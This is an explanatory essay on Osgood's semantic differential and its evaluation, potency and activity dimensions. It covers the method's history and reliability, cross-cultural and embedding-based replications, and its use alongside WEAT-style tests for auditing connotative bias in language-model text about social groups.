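# Osgood's semantic differential as a measure of connotative bias in language model output

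## What is a semantic differential, and what does it measure?

The semantic differential is a rating method that the American psychologist Charles Osgood developed in the early 1950s to measure the connotation of words, meaning the feelings and attitudes they carry. Raters place a concept such as *doctor* or *tree* on a series of scales between opposite adjectives, such as good and bad or strong and weak. Averaging their ratings gives a numerical profile of the concept. Three dimensions, together called EPA, capture most of the information in these profiles: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

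Psychologists, sociologists and market researchers have used the method for some seventy years. It also suits a newer use, studying text written by language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. These models write a great deal about people, and the tone of that text alone can flatter or belittle a social group. One common type of test for such bias looks at which words a model associates with which groups. It is less clear whether ratings on three dimensions catch bias that those tests miss, and how much of a method designed for human raters still applies when a machine wrote the text or does the rating.

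### Connotation and denotation

A word's denotation is what it literally refers to, and its connotation is the feeling or attitude it carries beyond that. *Slim* and *scrawny* could both describe the same thin person, but *slim* is a compliment, while *scrawny* is an insult that also makes the person sound weak.

Psychologists had theories about such feelings long before they could measure them. *Surveying Cultures* (Heise, 2010), a sociologist's history and handbook of these ratings, traces the idea of three dimensions to Wilhelm Wundt, who in 1897 used introspection to sort feelings by whether they were pleasant or unpleasant, arousing or subduing, tense or relaxed. Louis Thurstone and other attitude researchers of the 1920s measured opinions numerically, but only on a single line from unfavourable to favourable, so their scales could not distinguish a thing people like and respect from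 a thing people like and pity.

Osgood came to the problem from synesthesia, in which a sensation in one sense sets off a sensation in another. In the experiments that interested him, people listened to classical music and named the moods or colours it suggested, and their answers agreed to a surprising degree. Other people translated mood adjectives into colours with no music playing, and they agreed even more. The regularity seemed to lie in the words. Osgood then had people judge social stereotypes and found that scales with quite different literal meanings, among them fair–unfair, high–low, kind–cruel and valuable–worthless, all correlated at .90 or better. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly; 0 means no linear relation.)

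That overlap made measurement possible. Because many adjective pairs express much the same distinction, a researcher can use a few dimensions, rather than a separate number for every pair, to locate any concept in what Osgood called a semantic space.

### How the ratings work

*The Measurement of Meaning* (Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum, 1967; first published in 1957) presents the semantic differential as a general technique with no fixed test form. A researcher has to build or borrow an instrument for each purpose, starting with the choice of concepts. Osgood's team wanted the concepts to be as varied as possible and tried to balance good ones with bad ones and strong ones with weak ones, because if every concept is strong, strength cannot show up as a way in which concepts differ.

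The bipolar scales have opposite adjectives at their ends. Darnell (1964), in *A Technique for Determining the Evaluative Discrimination Capacity and Polarity*, shows the usual form. The concept, say TREE, is at the top of the page. The scales (good–bad, happy–sad, large–small) are below it, each a row of seven boxes between two adjectives. A rater who connects trees with *good* marks the box beside that word for "extremely", the second box for "quite" and the third for "slightly". The middle box means that neither adjective fits better than the other. Researchers code the boxes from 1 to 7 or, equivalently, from −3 to +3, with the low numbers at the bad, weak and passive ends.

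Darnell cites an estimate that people can make 10 to 20 such judgments a minute, and can keep up 5 to 10 a minute for an hour. The method can also record fine distinctions, since five independent seven-point scales allow 16,807 different patterns of response. It is called a differential because these patterns differentiate concepts. In an early example from Osgood, subjects rated both *eager* and *burning* as very active, but they placed *burning* toward hot and slightly toward bad, and *eager* well toward good and neither hot nor cold.

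The researcher then averages over raters, because one person's marks are noisy. Darnell reports a study in which people repeated their ratings after four weeks, and the median correlation between the two occasions was only .66. Heise, reviewing such studies in 1969, estimated that about two-fifths of the variation in ratings of any single concept was random error. Another quarter came from momentary departures from the rater's usual view, a quarter from bias or lasting differences between a rater and the population, and the remaining tenth from people using the scales differently.

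Averaging removes much of this, but it relies on the assumption that the raters share a connotation, which the average then estimates. Heise openly acknowledges that in a survey of a culture's sentiments, disagreement between respondents is a nuisance, and the ideal item is one that everybody answers the same way. A semantic differential score therefore describes a population's typical reaction and is a poor guide to any one reader's.

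### From many scales to three dimensions

The last step is factor analysis, a statistical method for finding how many separate things a large set of scales measures. If concepts that score high on good–bad nearly always score high on nice–awful too, the two scales carry almost the same information, and one underlying dimension could replace both. Factor analysis looks for such dimensions across all the scales at once. It starts with the correlations between every pair of scales and computes the dimension, or factor, that accounts for the most variation, then the one that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on until further factors add little.

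Each scale ends up with a loading on each factor, which is the correlation between the two. With all scores in standard units, the position of concept *i* on scale *j* is then roughly

x(i, j) ≈ a(j)·E(i) + b(j)·P(i) + c(j)·A(i)

where E, P and A are the concept's positions on the three dimensions and a, b and c are the scale's loadings. The square of a loading is the share of the scale's variance that the factor accounts for. The mathematics supplies no names. Researchers look at which scales load heavily on a factor and decide what to call it.

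Some loadings for American English, from a 1975 analysis of 21 language communities by Osgood, William May and Murray Miron, illustrate this. Heise reprints them without their plus and minus signs.

| Scale | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice–awful | .94 | .15 | .08 |
| good–bad | .92 | .09 | .12 |
| powerful–powerless | .22 | .68 | .08 |
| big–little | .01 | .68 | .29 |
| fast–slow | .14 | .20 | .61 |
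| young–old | .32 | .39 | .45 |

The nice–awful scale measures almost pure evaluation, which accounts for 88% of its variance (.94 squared). Activity accounts for only 37% of the variance in fast–slow, the best activity scale in English. Young–old mixes evaluation, potency and activity. Evaluation is easier to measure cleanly than potency or activity, and activity scores should have wider error bars than evaluation scores.

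Once the loadings are known, researchers score a concept by averaging its ratings on the scales that load on each dimension, which gives three scores. In the 1970s, Heise shortened the procedure further by using one scale per dimension, with a cluster of adjectives at each end (*good, helpful, nice, sweet* against *bad, unhelpful, awful, sour*). He estimated that a person could rate 100 concepts in a sitting this way, compared with about ten when using ten separate scales per dimension.

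### The 1957 studies

In the most elaborate study in the 1957 book, 100 undergraduates rated 20 concepts on 76 scales, each defined by a pair of adjectives from *Roget's Thesaurus*. Each student was paid for three hours' work and would have needed to average about eight judgments a minute to finish all 1,520 in that time. The team pooled the ratings and correlated every pair of scales, for 2,850 correlations in all.

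Evaluation was the first factor, potency the second and activity the third. Summarizing this and other analyses, *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957) puts evaluation at roughly half to three-quarters of the extractable variance, the variation that the factors could account for. Potency typically accounted for about half as much as evaluation, and activity for the same as potency or a little less. These proportions can only be rough, because if evaluation accounted for three-quarters, potency at half that size would bring the total above 100%. The lower estimate does add up, with about half for evaluation and about a quarter for each of the others.

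The same three dimensions kept appearing when the material changed. *The Measurement of Meaning* also covers ratings of sonar signals on 50 scales, ratings of paintings on 40, and direct judgments of how similar adjectives are. *Bi-dimensional semantic scales*, a later paper on modelling word meaning, notes that by 1955 Osgood and Suci had run two kinds of factor analysis on an initial set of 50 scales and got the same three factors from both. Other factors turned up too, but they varied between analyses. Critics soon questioned whether even the first three still appear when all the concepts come from one narrow field.

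The semantic differential needs three dimensions (good-bad, strong-weak and active-passive) because they vary separately, even though the first accounts for much of the variation in ratings. *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957) notes that heroes and pacifists can both be good, but only the hero is strong. Darnell gives an example of every combination. His good examples are an athlete (strong, active), an army reserve (strong, passive), a kitten (weak, active) and an antique chair (weak, passive). His bad examples are a rogue elephant (strong, active), quicksand (strong, passive), a housefly (weak, active) and a derelict (weak, passive). A good-bad scale alone would not distinguish the athlete from the antique chair.

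### An atlas of 360 words

The first large published collection of ratings, by James Jenkins, Wallace Russell and George Suci, appeared in 1958 and gave average ratings for 360 words on 20 scales. Heise describes how they made it. In all, 270 women and 270 men from an introductory psychology course volunteered as raters. The researchers split the words into 18 booklets of 20 words each and gave each booklet to 30 people, so every average comes from 30 ratings. About a fifth of the words came from earlier experiments on free association. The researchers chose others because they expected extreme profiles, wanted to repeat older measurements, or found the words interesting.

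The choice of scales reflects early uncertainty about how many dimensions would prove reliable. Eight scales covered evaluation, three covered potency and three covered activity. Another six covered tautness, novelty and receptivity, with two scales for each of these candidate factors, which were later dropped.

When the team collected new ratings for 20 of the words four weeks later, the new averages correlated at .97 with the old ones. The corresponding figure for individuals over the same interval was .66, and this difference is the best argument for averaging. The two numbers do not measure quite the same thing, but the gap is too large to be explained by that.

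The atlas lists raw averages on a 1-to-7 scale, so subtracting 4 shows the direction and distance of a rating from the midpoint. *Abortion* averages 6.43 on good–bad (2.43 steps toward bad), 2.67 on weak–strong (1.33 steps toward weak) and 2.73 on active–passive (1.27 steps toward active). These associations are not part of the word's dictionary definition, and students today would probably give different ratings. An atlas records how a particular group of people felt at a particular time, so anyone who uses old ratings to score new text builds that group's feelings into the scores.

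### Measuring the distance between two concepts

Once concepts are points in a space, the natural way to compare two of them is to measure how far apart they lie. Osgood's team used the ordinary straight-line distance and called it D. Take the difference between the two concepts on each dimension, square the differences, add them up and take the square root:

D = √[(E₁ − E₂)² + (P₁ − P₂)² + (A₁ − A₂)²]

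*Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* (Hoey and MacKinnon, 2019), for example, reports profiles from a 2015 survey of 1,742 people in the United States. The scales ran from −4.3 to +4.3 instead of −3 to +3. *Doctor* was rated (2.7, 3.0, 0.2), meaning very good, very strong and barely active. *Politician* was rated (−0.9, 2.3, 1.5).

These Americans' ratings of doctors and politicians differ by 3.6 on evaluation, 0.7 on potency and 1.3 on activity. The squares of these differences add up to 15.14, and the distance between the two groups is the square root of that sum, about 3.9. Evaluation accounts for 86% of the squared distance. The Americans saw doctors and politicians as similarly powerful, so the distance mostly reflects how much they liked each group.

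The square root is easy to forget when calculating the distance. Hoey and MacKinnon look for the word closest to the point (−1.0, 2.0, 2.0), find *politician*, and give the Euclidean distance as 0.35. That figure is the sum of the squared differences, and the distance is its square root, 0.59. Omitting the square root doesn't change which word is nearest, but the 0.35 isn't comparable with a D from another study.

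Osgood's team rejected correlation as a way to compare the two profiles because, as Darnell explains, it ignores differences in level. If one concept is at (2, 3, 1) and another is at (−1, 0, −2), their profiles correlate perfectly, because the second is three points lower throughout. Yet people see the first concept as good, strong and somewhat active, and the second as somewhat bad, neither strong nor weak, and passive. D reflects this difference in level and equals 5.2 here.

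D measures the size of a difference but not its direction, so a group that sounds weaker and a group that sounds nastier can be equally far from the rest. D also depends on the scores used to compute it. Computing it over the atlas's 20 raw scales gives evaluation more weight than potency, because eight of those scales measure evaluation and only three measure potency. For most purposes, the separate differences in evaluation, potency, and activity are more informative than D, and a careful study reports both.

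### What the three numbers stand for

Osgood's title described the method as a measurement of meaning, but reviewers agreed that it did not measure meaning. The linguist Uriel Weinreich argued in 1958 that the ratings capture the emotional associations of words rather than what the words mean. Osgood largely conceded the point. By 1962 he was writing about "affective meaning systems", and according to Heise he made a considerable effort to redefine the method as a measure of feeling.

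Osgood's own team had already found the strongest evidence for Weinreich's view. Darnell notes that they could not work backwards from a point in the space to the concept that produced it. The coordinates (2.7, 3.0, 0.2) don't show that the word has to do with medicine. Because the semantic differential measures connotation and not denotation, it is useful for studying tone separately from content.

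Emotion researchers use three closely related dimensions, abbreviated VAD: valence (pleasant or unpleasant), arousal (excited or calm) and dominance (in control or controlled). Valence roughly matches Osgood's evaluation, arousal matches activity and dominance matches potency, so VAD lists the dimensions in a different order from EPA (evaluation, potency, activity).

The match is loosest for dominance. In 1994, Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang had people rate 21 pictures on semantic differential scales and on cartoon scales for pleasure, arousal and dominance. The two methods gave closely matching ratings for pleasure and arousal, but the cartoon dominance ratings mainly followed the pleasure ratings. Heise suspects that the dominance drawings, in which a large figure shrinks to a tiny one, measure pride versus shame.

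Potency ratings also differ from dominance ratings in that potency describes the concept, whereas dominance usually describes how much control the rater feels. An earthquake is strong, but people who think about one may feel helpless, so the word can score high on potency and low on dominance. A researcher who substitutes dominance ratings for potency ratings may get the sign wrong, or may measure evaluation (good versus bad) twice.

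Research on stereotypes commonly uses two dimensions, warmth (whether a group means well) and competence (whether it can carry out its intentions). Warmth is close to evaluation. A 2008 review by Wolfgang Scholl, which Heise summarises, indirectly supports that link. Scholl compared research on feelings, verbal and non-verbal communication, behaviour and personality, and found dimensions of power, activation and affiliation. The affiliation dimension, which runs from sympathy to hostility, coincides with evaluation.

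Competence is a looser match for potency. Competence is desirable, so ratings of it should also reflect evaluation, and power does not require skill, since a politician can be powerful and inept. Activity has no counterpart in the warmth-competence scheme. Findings about warmth and competence can suggest what to look for in EPA scores, but warmth and competence ratings cannot simply be relabelled as EPA scores.

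### Language models and bias audits

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making these predictions repeatedly. It also learns how people write about one another. A bias audit systematically tests whether a model treats or describes social groups differently when all else is equal. Typically, the researcher sends the model the same request many times, changing only a name, a pronoun or a nationality, and compares the replies.

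An auditor who compares the replies for false statements, refusals or insults can still miss differences in connotation. Suppose a model writes two short biographies of clinic managers with identical careers. One manager "persuaded the board to fund a new ward". The other "was grateful when the board agreed to fund a new ward". Both sentences are friendly and could be true of the same event, but the second presents the funding as a favour to the manager rather than something the manager made happen. If the model uses the second wording mostly with women's names, it makes women sound weak without stating anything false about them.

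Single word choices can have the same effect. In the 2015 survey that Hoey and MacKinnon use, *doctor* scores 2.95 on potency and *nurse* 1.9, so a model's choice between these job titles for an invented character changes the character's potency by about a point. A word can also combine warmth with weakness. Heise reports that American students in the 1970s rated *baby* at 1.6 on evaluation, −2.2 on potency and 2.5 on activity. Descriptions of old or disabled people that shifted toward higher evaluation and lower potency would read as affectionate, and a tool that scores only positive against negative would rate them as positive.

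Suppose an audit found that a model's descriptions of one group averaged (1.8, 1.5, 0.5) on evaluation, potency and activity, and its descriptions of another averaged (1.8, −0.5, 0.5). The groups have the same evaluation and activity scores, so the distance between them, D = 2.0, comes entirely from potency.

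## How well do the three dimensions hold up with human raters?

A two-point gap in potency is informative only if people use the strong–weak scale as the method assumes. They have to treat the two adjectives as opposites, mark the middle box when they feel neutral, and treat the steps between boxes as equal. The average of their ratings must not hide important disagreement, and the scale has to mean the same thing to them whatever they are rating. This last assumption causes the most trouble, especially with words for social groups.

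### Opposites, midpoints and steps

The adjectives in a single pair can mostly be trusted as opposites. Heise explains that for the cross-cultural study Osgood, May and Miron published in 1975, ten fluent speakers of each language supplied the opposites, and the researchers kept only adjectives that had a familiar opposite.

The three dimensions are more open to doubt when researchers use several words to describe each end of a rating scale. In *Ousiometrics*, Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues (2026) examined the instructions behind two widely used norm lexicons, which are lists of words with average human ratings. In one, the passive end of the arousal scale covered both *calmness* and *sluggishness*, and the low end of the dominance scale covered both *weak* and *cared-for*. In the other, the unhappy end of the valence scale included *bored*, although boredom is also a state of low arousal.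 Two people who feel the same about a concept may rate it differently because they are thinking of different words from the scale's description.

Osgood's team often labelled the middle box "neither, or equally". A rater who finds *Wednesday* neither strong nor weak will mark this box. So will a rater who finds a refugee both strong, for having survived, and weak, for having no legal standing. Both answers are scored 0. Darnell mentions a 1961 study in which raters could neither interpret nor apply the scale that best measured the main factor. Raters confused by a scale are likely to mark the middle too.

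Unequal spacing between the boxes is a smaller worry. Osgood's team checked nine common scales and found the spacing about equal, though Darnell points out that there was no such evidence for the less common ones. Heise later ran a bigger test, using ratings of 650 social identities and 600 behaviours on nine-box scales. (He had added a box labelled "infinitely" at each end because, with seven, *friend* and *God* could both be rated "extremely good".) He estimated the real spacing from the pattern of responses and found that it varied somewhat with the dimension, with whether people were rating nouns or verbs, and with whether the good end was on the left. The outermost step was 1 to 1.5 times as wide as the next one in. Errors of that size would blur comparisons between extreme concepts but could hardly create a two-point gap. Heise's later instrument, a line with 39 positions, largely avoids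 the problem.

### Concept–scale interaction

A scale can change meaning when people apply it to a different kind of concept, an effect known as concept–scale interaction. People call a stove hot because of its temperature, but they call a person hot for being attractive or quick-tempered, and cold for being unfriendly. The person's rating is mostly a feeling about the person. Even across varied concepts, hot–cold mixes two dimensions. In the Italian data from the 1975 study, it loaded .51 on evaluation and .39 on activity.

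In Heise's example, people rate *lemon* at about +1 on good–bad and kind–cruel. Sweet–sour is normally an excellent evaluation scale (it loads .90 in English), but most people would probably give a lemon −2 on it because lemons are sour. The average of the three scales is then 0, so a fruit that people mildly like is scored as neutral. If nine other scales are at +1 and only sweet–sour is at −2, the average is 0.7. Adding scales therefore reduces the error but takes more of the raters' time. Heise's clusters of adjectives take less time and reduce the error by discouraging people from taking any one adjective literally, but they can also make ratings vague, which is what Dodds and colleagues complain about.

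A scale can also keep its literal meaning while its connection with good and bad reverses. Darnell's example is weight, which is desirable in a football player and undesirable in a jockey. He shows that pooling ratings of different concepts can hide such reversals. Suppose people rate profits and losses on good–bad and large–small, and the two scales have a correlation of 1 for profits, because larger profits seem better, and −1 for losses, because larger losses seem worse. The correlation in the pooled ratings is 0, which would lead a factor analyst to conclude that size has nothing to do with goodness.

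To find out how common this is, Darnell asked people to rate the best and worst imaginable examples of 20 concepts on 75 scales. If they agreed about which end of a scale suited the best example, he counted the scale as evaluative for that concept. Earlier factor analyses had classed 46 of the scales as not evaluative, but 44 of those were evaluative for at least one concept. Each scale was tested on 20 concepts, so a few may have qualified by chance. Even so, the results make it hard to treat potency and activity scales as free of evaluation when people rate a particular kind of thing.

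In 1963 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman pointed out that some apparent changes of meaning come instead from differences in response style, because some people exaggerate their ratings while others tone them down. Suppose people see the politician Adlai Stevenson as pleasurable and masculine. Raters who exaggerate will mark him as very pleasurable and very masculine, so the two scales will correlate positively. For *my mother*, the same raters exaggerate both *pleasurable* and *feminine*, and the correlation turns negative, although the words still mean the same thing to everyone. According to Heise, Kahneman could explain all but the obvious literal cases in this way.

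### When all the concepts are alike

The 1957 analyses used deliberately varied concepts, and Darnell argues that the three dimensions depend heavily on that choice. In 1961, Osgood and two colleagues had American students rate statements describing different ways to live. The scales covered all three dimensions, but evaluation, potency and activity merged into a single factor, which the researchers called successfulness. Harry Triandis studied job-related concepts and found that evaluation split into two factors, while potency and activity merged into a minor "dynamism" factor. The factors also differed somewhat between managers' and workers' ratings.

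Heise covered these disputes in his 1969 review and later concluded that the cross-cultural work had neutralised many of them. For narrow sets of concepts, that seems too optimistic. Mayerberg and Bean (1978), in *Two Types of Factors in the Analysis of Semantic Differential Attitude Data*, report two attitude studies in which the scales did not form the expected dimensions. In one, 311 graduate students rated six mathematical concepts, such as *algebra* and *statistics*, on 14 scales all meant to measure evaluation. The analysis produced nine factors. *Simple* and *easy* formed one, *valuable*, *meaningful*, *important* and *useful* formed another, and good–bad formed one by itself. In the other study, 584 first-year students rated three concepts about themselves and three about studying, using five scales for each of Osgood's dimensions. The analysis produced 14 factors, and the scales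 did not group into evaluation, potency and activity.

These results do not overturn Osgood's. Mayerberg and Bean treated each pairing of a concept with a scale as a separate variable and correlated these variables across people, so their factors describe how people differ in attitude. Osgood was mainly interested in how concepts differ in connotation, and six concepts are too few to settle that. But a researcher who borrows five "potency" scales and sums the ratings, without checking that the scales correlate for the concepts being studied, may be combining unrelated measures.

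The evidence for words about people is more encouraging. In *A Quantitative Method for Separation of Semantic Subspaces*, Tzeng reanalysed ratings that 50 Finnish men had given to 25 concepts, nearly all of them people, including relatives, a policeman and a thief. The men used 59 scales, including 12 standard ones for evaluation, potency and activity. For those 12, three dimensions captured about 95% of the variation that the analysis retained. The method turns the factors toward the standard scales, which favours this result but does not guarantee that three dimensions will be enough.

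Two of the four activity scales also loaded on the evaluation factor, so activity was again less distinct. The ratings had four further dimensions, which Tzeng named morality, predictability, humility and sociability. If a model described one group as steady and another as erratic, the two descriptions might therefore differ little on evaluation, potency or activity.

### Words for social groups

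Literal readings do the most harm when the concept is a group of people. Young–old is one of the four activity scales that Osgood, May and Miron recommended for English. People who rate *pensioners* on it will mark them toward the passive end because pensioners are old, whatever else they feel about them. *Old people* and *old age* are among the most passive concepts in the cross-cultural ratings, and literal answers may account for part of this. Heise's activity scale had *old* at the passive end in the 1980s, but a later version runs from *fast, noisy, lively* to *slow, quiet, lifeless*.

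Other scales have the same defect. Mayerberg and Bean used masculine–feminine as one of their potency scales, and the 50 American scales in the 1975 study included white–black. Comparing women with men on a potency score that includes masculine–feminine is circular, because the score already counts "masculine" as more potent.

Averages are also least trustworthy here. If half the raters place a religious group at +2 on evaluation and the other half at −2, the average is 0, just as it might be for *Wednesday*. On Heise's 1969 figures, lasting disagreement of this kind could account for as much as 35% of the variation in ratings of a single concept. Adding more raters of the same kind makes the average more stable but no more representative.

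Heise treats such disagreement as a nuisance and allows researchers to drop respondents who know the culture poorly or give them less weight. That is sensible for someone mapping a dominant culture, but in a bias audit it could discount the people the words describe. The cross-cultural project surveyed white and black American teenagers separately, and their results differed. Fast–slow was the best activity scale for both samples, but it loaded .61 on activity for the white sample and only .36 for the black sample. Two of the black sample's next best activity scales, beat–straight and jive–straight, loaded far more on evaluation (.62 and .56) than on activity (.21 and .19). The figures come from slightly different analyses, but a single set of "American" scales would clearly have suited one sample better than the other.

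### Do other languages share the dimensions?

Reviewers of the 1957 book suspected that the three dimensions were peculiar to English and that translators had carried them into other languages. For the 1975 study, Osgood's team therefore translated only a list of 100 nouns, such as *bread*, *thunder* and *policeman*. In each of 21 language communities, 100 teenage boys gave an adjective for every noun, which produced 10,000 responses per community. A computer program selected adjectives that were common, went with many nouns and did not duplicate one another. Local speakers supplied their opposites to form 50 scales, and another 200 boys in each community rated the nouns on them. The team then put all 1,050 scales into one factor analysis.

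The first three factors were evaluation, potency and activity, and scales from every community contributed to each. Because the scales came from the boys' own adjectives, this is the best evidence that the dimensions are not an artifact of English. But the dimensions were not equally strong everywhere, as shown by the highest loading on each dimension in five of the languages.

| Language | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
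|---|---|---|---|
| English | .94 | .68 | .61 |
| Cantonese | .92 | .76 | .68 |
| Arabic | .90 | .51 | .35 |
| Hindi | .83 | .47 | .47 |
| Kannada | .78 | .45 | .50 |

Activity accounts for only about 12% of the variance in the best Arabic activity scale. Arabic strong–weak loads almost equally on evaluation (.43) and potency (.42), and Hindi fast–slow loads more on potency (.47) than on activity (.32). The raters were all boys, mostly from city schools. This made the samples comparable, but they can't show whether the dimensions are universal because they include no girls or adults.

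Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) returned to the question with much longer word lists in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*. They used norm lexicons of 4,905 Polish, 13,915 English and 1,031 French words, rated for valence, arousal and, except in French, dominance.

Their method represents each word as a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers that a computer derives from the contexts in which the word appears in a large body of text. These numbers are the word's coordinates in a space where words used in similar ways are close together. Within each language, the researchers looked for the direction in that space along which the human ratings rise. To compare these directions across languages, they used vectors that other researchers had already aligned so that a word and its translation are close together.

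They measured agreement between two directions, g₁ and g₂, by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)

The top line multiplies the matching coordinates of the two directions and adds up the results, and the bottom line removes the effect of length. The cosine is 1 if the directions coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Resampling the words many times gave these 95% intervals:

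| Languages | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Polish | 0.87–0.89 | 0.79–0.82 | 0.64–0.72 |
| English and French | 0.69–0.80 | 0.64–0.73 | no French ratings |
| Polish and French | 0.64–0.75 | 0.65–0.74 | no French ratings |

The English and Polish valence directions are less than 30 degrees apart, and the dominance directions are 44 to 50 degrees apart. Even 44 to 50 degrees is substantial agreement, because two random directions in such a large space are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart. The researchers shuffled the ratings among the words 1,000 times and confirmed that chance could not explain the match for any pair of languages.

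Sikora and colleagues looked for words that lay toward one language's side to see where the Polish and English dominance directions differed. Words for rulers, warlords and demons lay toward the Polish side, and words for kitchens, meals and paperwork lay toward the English side. They suggest that Polish dominance is more about sweeping power and English dominance more about control over daily life. A more mundane possible explanation is that the two groups of raters understood the question differently, with some judging how powerful a thing is and others how much in control it makes them feel.

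The ranking of the dimensions is clear only for English and Polish. In the comparisons with French, the valence and arousal intervals overlap, perhaps because a direction based on only about 1,000 words is less exact, which tends to lower the cosine. Noise may also explain some, but probably not all, of the gap for dominance. The English vectors predicted dominance ratings better than arousal ratings (correlations of .65 and .55), yet arousal agreed better between English and Polish. Sikora and colleagues warn that differences in the word lists or the underlying texts could be mistaken for cultural differences. Some of the clusters they found consisted of Polish place names and Québécois surnames.

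### Are the axes in the right place?

Dodds and colleagues make a more basic objection. They accept that a few dimensions can summarise connotation but argue that valence, arousal and dominance are the wrong ones. Their evidence is a lexicon of about 20,000 English words and phrases. Raters saw four terms at a time and picked the highest and lowest on one dimension, which tends to give more consistent scores than rating scales.

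If the three dimensions were independent, their scores would be uncorrelated. In fact valence and dominance correlated at .49, and in an earlier lexicon of nearly 14,000 words the figure was .72. Dodds and colleagues therefore computed new axes along which the words spread out most. They named them goodness, aggression and structure, and then turned the first two by 45 degrees to get power and danger. In terms of the old scores (V, A and D), the new ones are approximately

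power = 0.50V + 0.48A + 0.72D

danger = −0.72V + 0.69A + 0.04D

structure = 0.48V + 0.55A − 0.69D

where a high structure score means a lack of structure. The researchers call this study of essential meaning ousiometrics, from a Greek word for essence. They also weighted the words by how often they occur in seven collections of text, from Jane Austen's novels to Twitter. The words lined up better with power and danger than with the old axes, and they leaned toward the safe end.

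The new axes are a rotation of the old ones, with one axis flipped, so every distance stays the same. Suppose descriptions of two groups differ by 0.2 on dominance and do not differ on valence or arousal. On the new axes they differ by 0.14 on power, 0.01 on danger and −0.14 on structure, and the distance D is still 0.2.

This reply defends D but not the interpretation of the separate scores, which are usually what an auditor wants. A gap that was purely in dominance is now about half power and half structure, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either description. D itself also changes if a researcher rescales the new axes, for example by giving each the same spread.

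The objection applies more to dominance than to Osgood's potency. The high end of the dominance scale included *important* and *influential*, which are close to compliments, so some correlation with valence was likely. The English potency scale, powerful–powerless, loaded only .22 on evaluation in the 1975 study. An auditor who has to use dominance ratings should check whether a gap in dominance only reflects a gap in valence.

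Evaluation is the most robust of the three dimensions. It appeared even when Osgood's team replaced the adjectives with pairs of drawings, such as a curvy line and a jagged one, and had people in five countries rate 50 concepts on them. Potency and activity appeared reasonably clearly in Finland, Germany and Japan but not in the United States or India. Both dimensions are still worth measuring, but a potency gap between two social groups needs to appear on several scales that make sense when applied to people before anyone relies on it.

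## What do word-association tests measure in language models?

Much of the research on bias in language models uses word-association tests instead of rating scales. These tests score how strongly words for groups are associated with words for attributes, and they are based on a psychology experiment, the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues describe the standard version in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (2021). A person sorts words or pictures into categories by pressing a left or a right key. In one round, flowers and pleasant words might share the left key while insects and unpleasant words share the right. In another round, flowers and insects swap keys. If the person is faster in the first round, the researcher infers that they associate flowers more closely with pleasantness. The test doesn't require people to state an opinion,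 which is useful when the categories are racial groups.

When people take the test twice, their two scores correlate at about .50 on average, so a single sitting is too noisy to measure one person's attitudes well, though it is good enough for comparing groups.

### From reaction times to word vectors

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to word embeddings, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that represent how words are used. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces reaction speed with the cosine of the angle between two vectors. They used existing 300-number vectors, which a method called GloVe had derived from about 840 billion words of web text.

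The test needs two lists of target words, such as flowers (X) and insects (Y), and two lists of attribute words, such as pleasant (A) and unpleasant (B). The association score of a single word *w* is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

Suppose *rose* has cosines of 0.30 and 0.20 with two pleasant words, and 0.10 and 0.00 with two unpleasant ones. Its score is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. Suppose also that *daisy* scores 0.10, *moth* 0.00 and *wasp* −0.10. The effect size for the two groups is

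d = (mean score of X − mean score of Y) / standard deviation of all the scores

The flowers average 0.15 and the insects −0.05, a difference of 0.20. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.112, so d is 1.79.

To check whether a result is due to chance, the tester divides the target words between the two groups in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large. Four words can be divided into two pairs in only six ways, so even a perfect separation would happen by chance one time in six. With eight words in each group, the 12,870 possible divisions are enough for a serious test.

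Caliskan and colleagues found the same associations in word vectors that earlier IAT studies had found in people. Flower names were more strongly associated with pleasant words than insect names were (d = 1.50), and European American names more strongly than African American names. In an online IAT, 28,108 people linked female words with the arts more than with mathematics, with an effect size of 0.82, compared with 1.06 in the vectors.

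A larger WEAT figure doesn't mean the vectors are more biased than the people, because it describes variation between words, while the human figure describes variation between people. The WEAT figure also cannot exceed 2, which it reaches when all the words within each group have the same score.

A high score need not reflect prejudice either. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a job title's association with female words correlated at .90 with the percentage of women in the job. The word vectors reflected a fact about the labour market, but the test would score a derogatory association in the same way.

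### A semantic differential with one scale

The WEAT formula looks unlike anything of Osgood's, but a little algebra connects them. Schröder, Schulz and Hammer (2024), in *The SAME Score*, give the main step. First scale every vector to length 1, which leaves the angles unchanged. The cosine of two vectors is then simply their product, w · a, and the average of a word's products with a whole list equals its product with the list's average vector. Writing ā and b̄ for the averages of the two attribute lists,

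s(w, A, B) = w · ā − w · b̄ = w · (ā − b̄)

The difference ā − b̄ is an arrow from the average unpleasant word to the average pleasant word. Call it g. Then

s(w, A, B) = |g| × cos(w, g)

Because *w* has length 1, cos(w, g) is the position of its projection on the line through g. The WEAT score is this position multiplied by the length of g, which is the same for every word tested. If g has length 0.5, the score of 0.20 for *rose* corresponds to a position of 0.40. The length of g cancels out of the effect size because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator.

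A WEAT with pleasant and unpleasant words places each target word on one bipolar scale, which measures evaluation. This scale resembles those that Heise built with a cluster of adjectives at each end, and its midpoint has the same ambiguity. A word scores 0 if it is equally similar to both lists, whether it is close to both or to neither.

A pleasantness test doesn't measure the other two dimensions, potency and activity. If a model's vectors put two groups at the same point on evaluation but two points apart on potency, the test can return an effect size of about zero. The tester can run it again with strong and weak words, but has to think of doing so. Many of the standard attribute lists don't measure any dimension of connotation cleanly. One test compares *executive*, *salary* and *office* with *home*, *parents* and *wedding*, which may differ in potency but differ mostly in subject matter.

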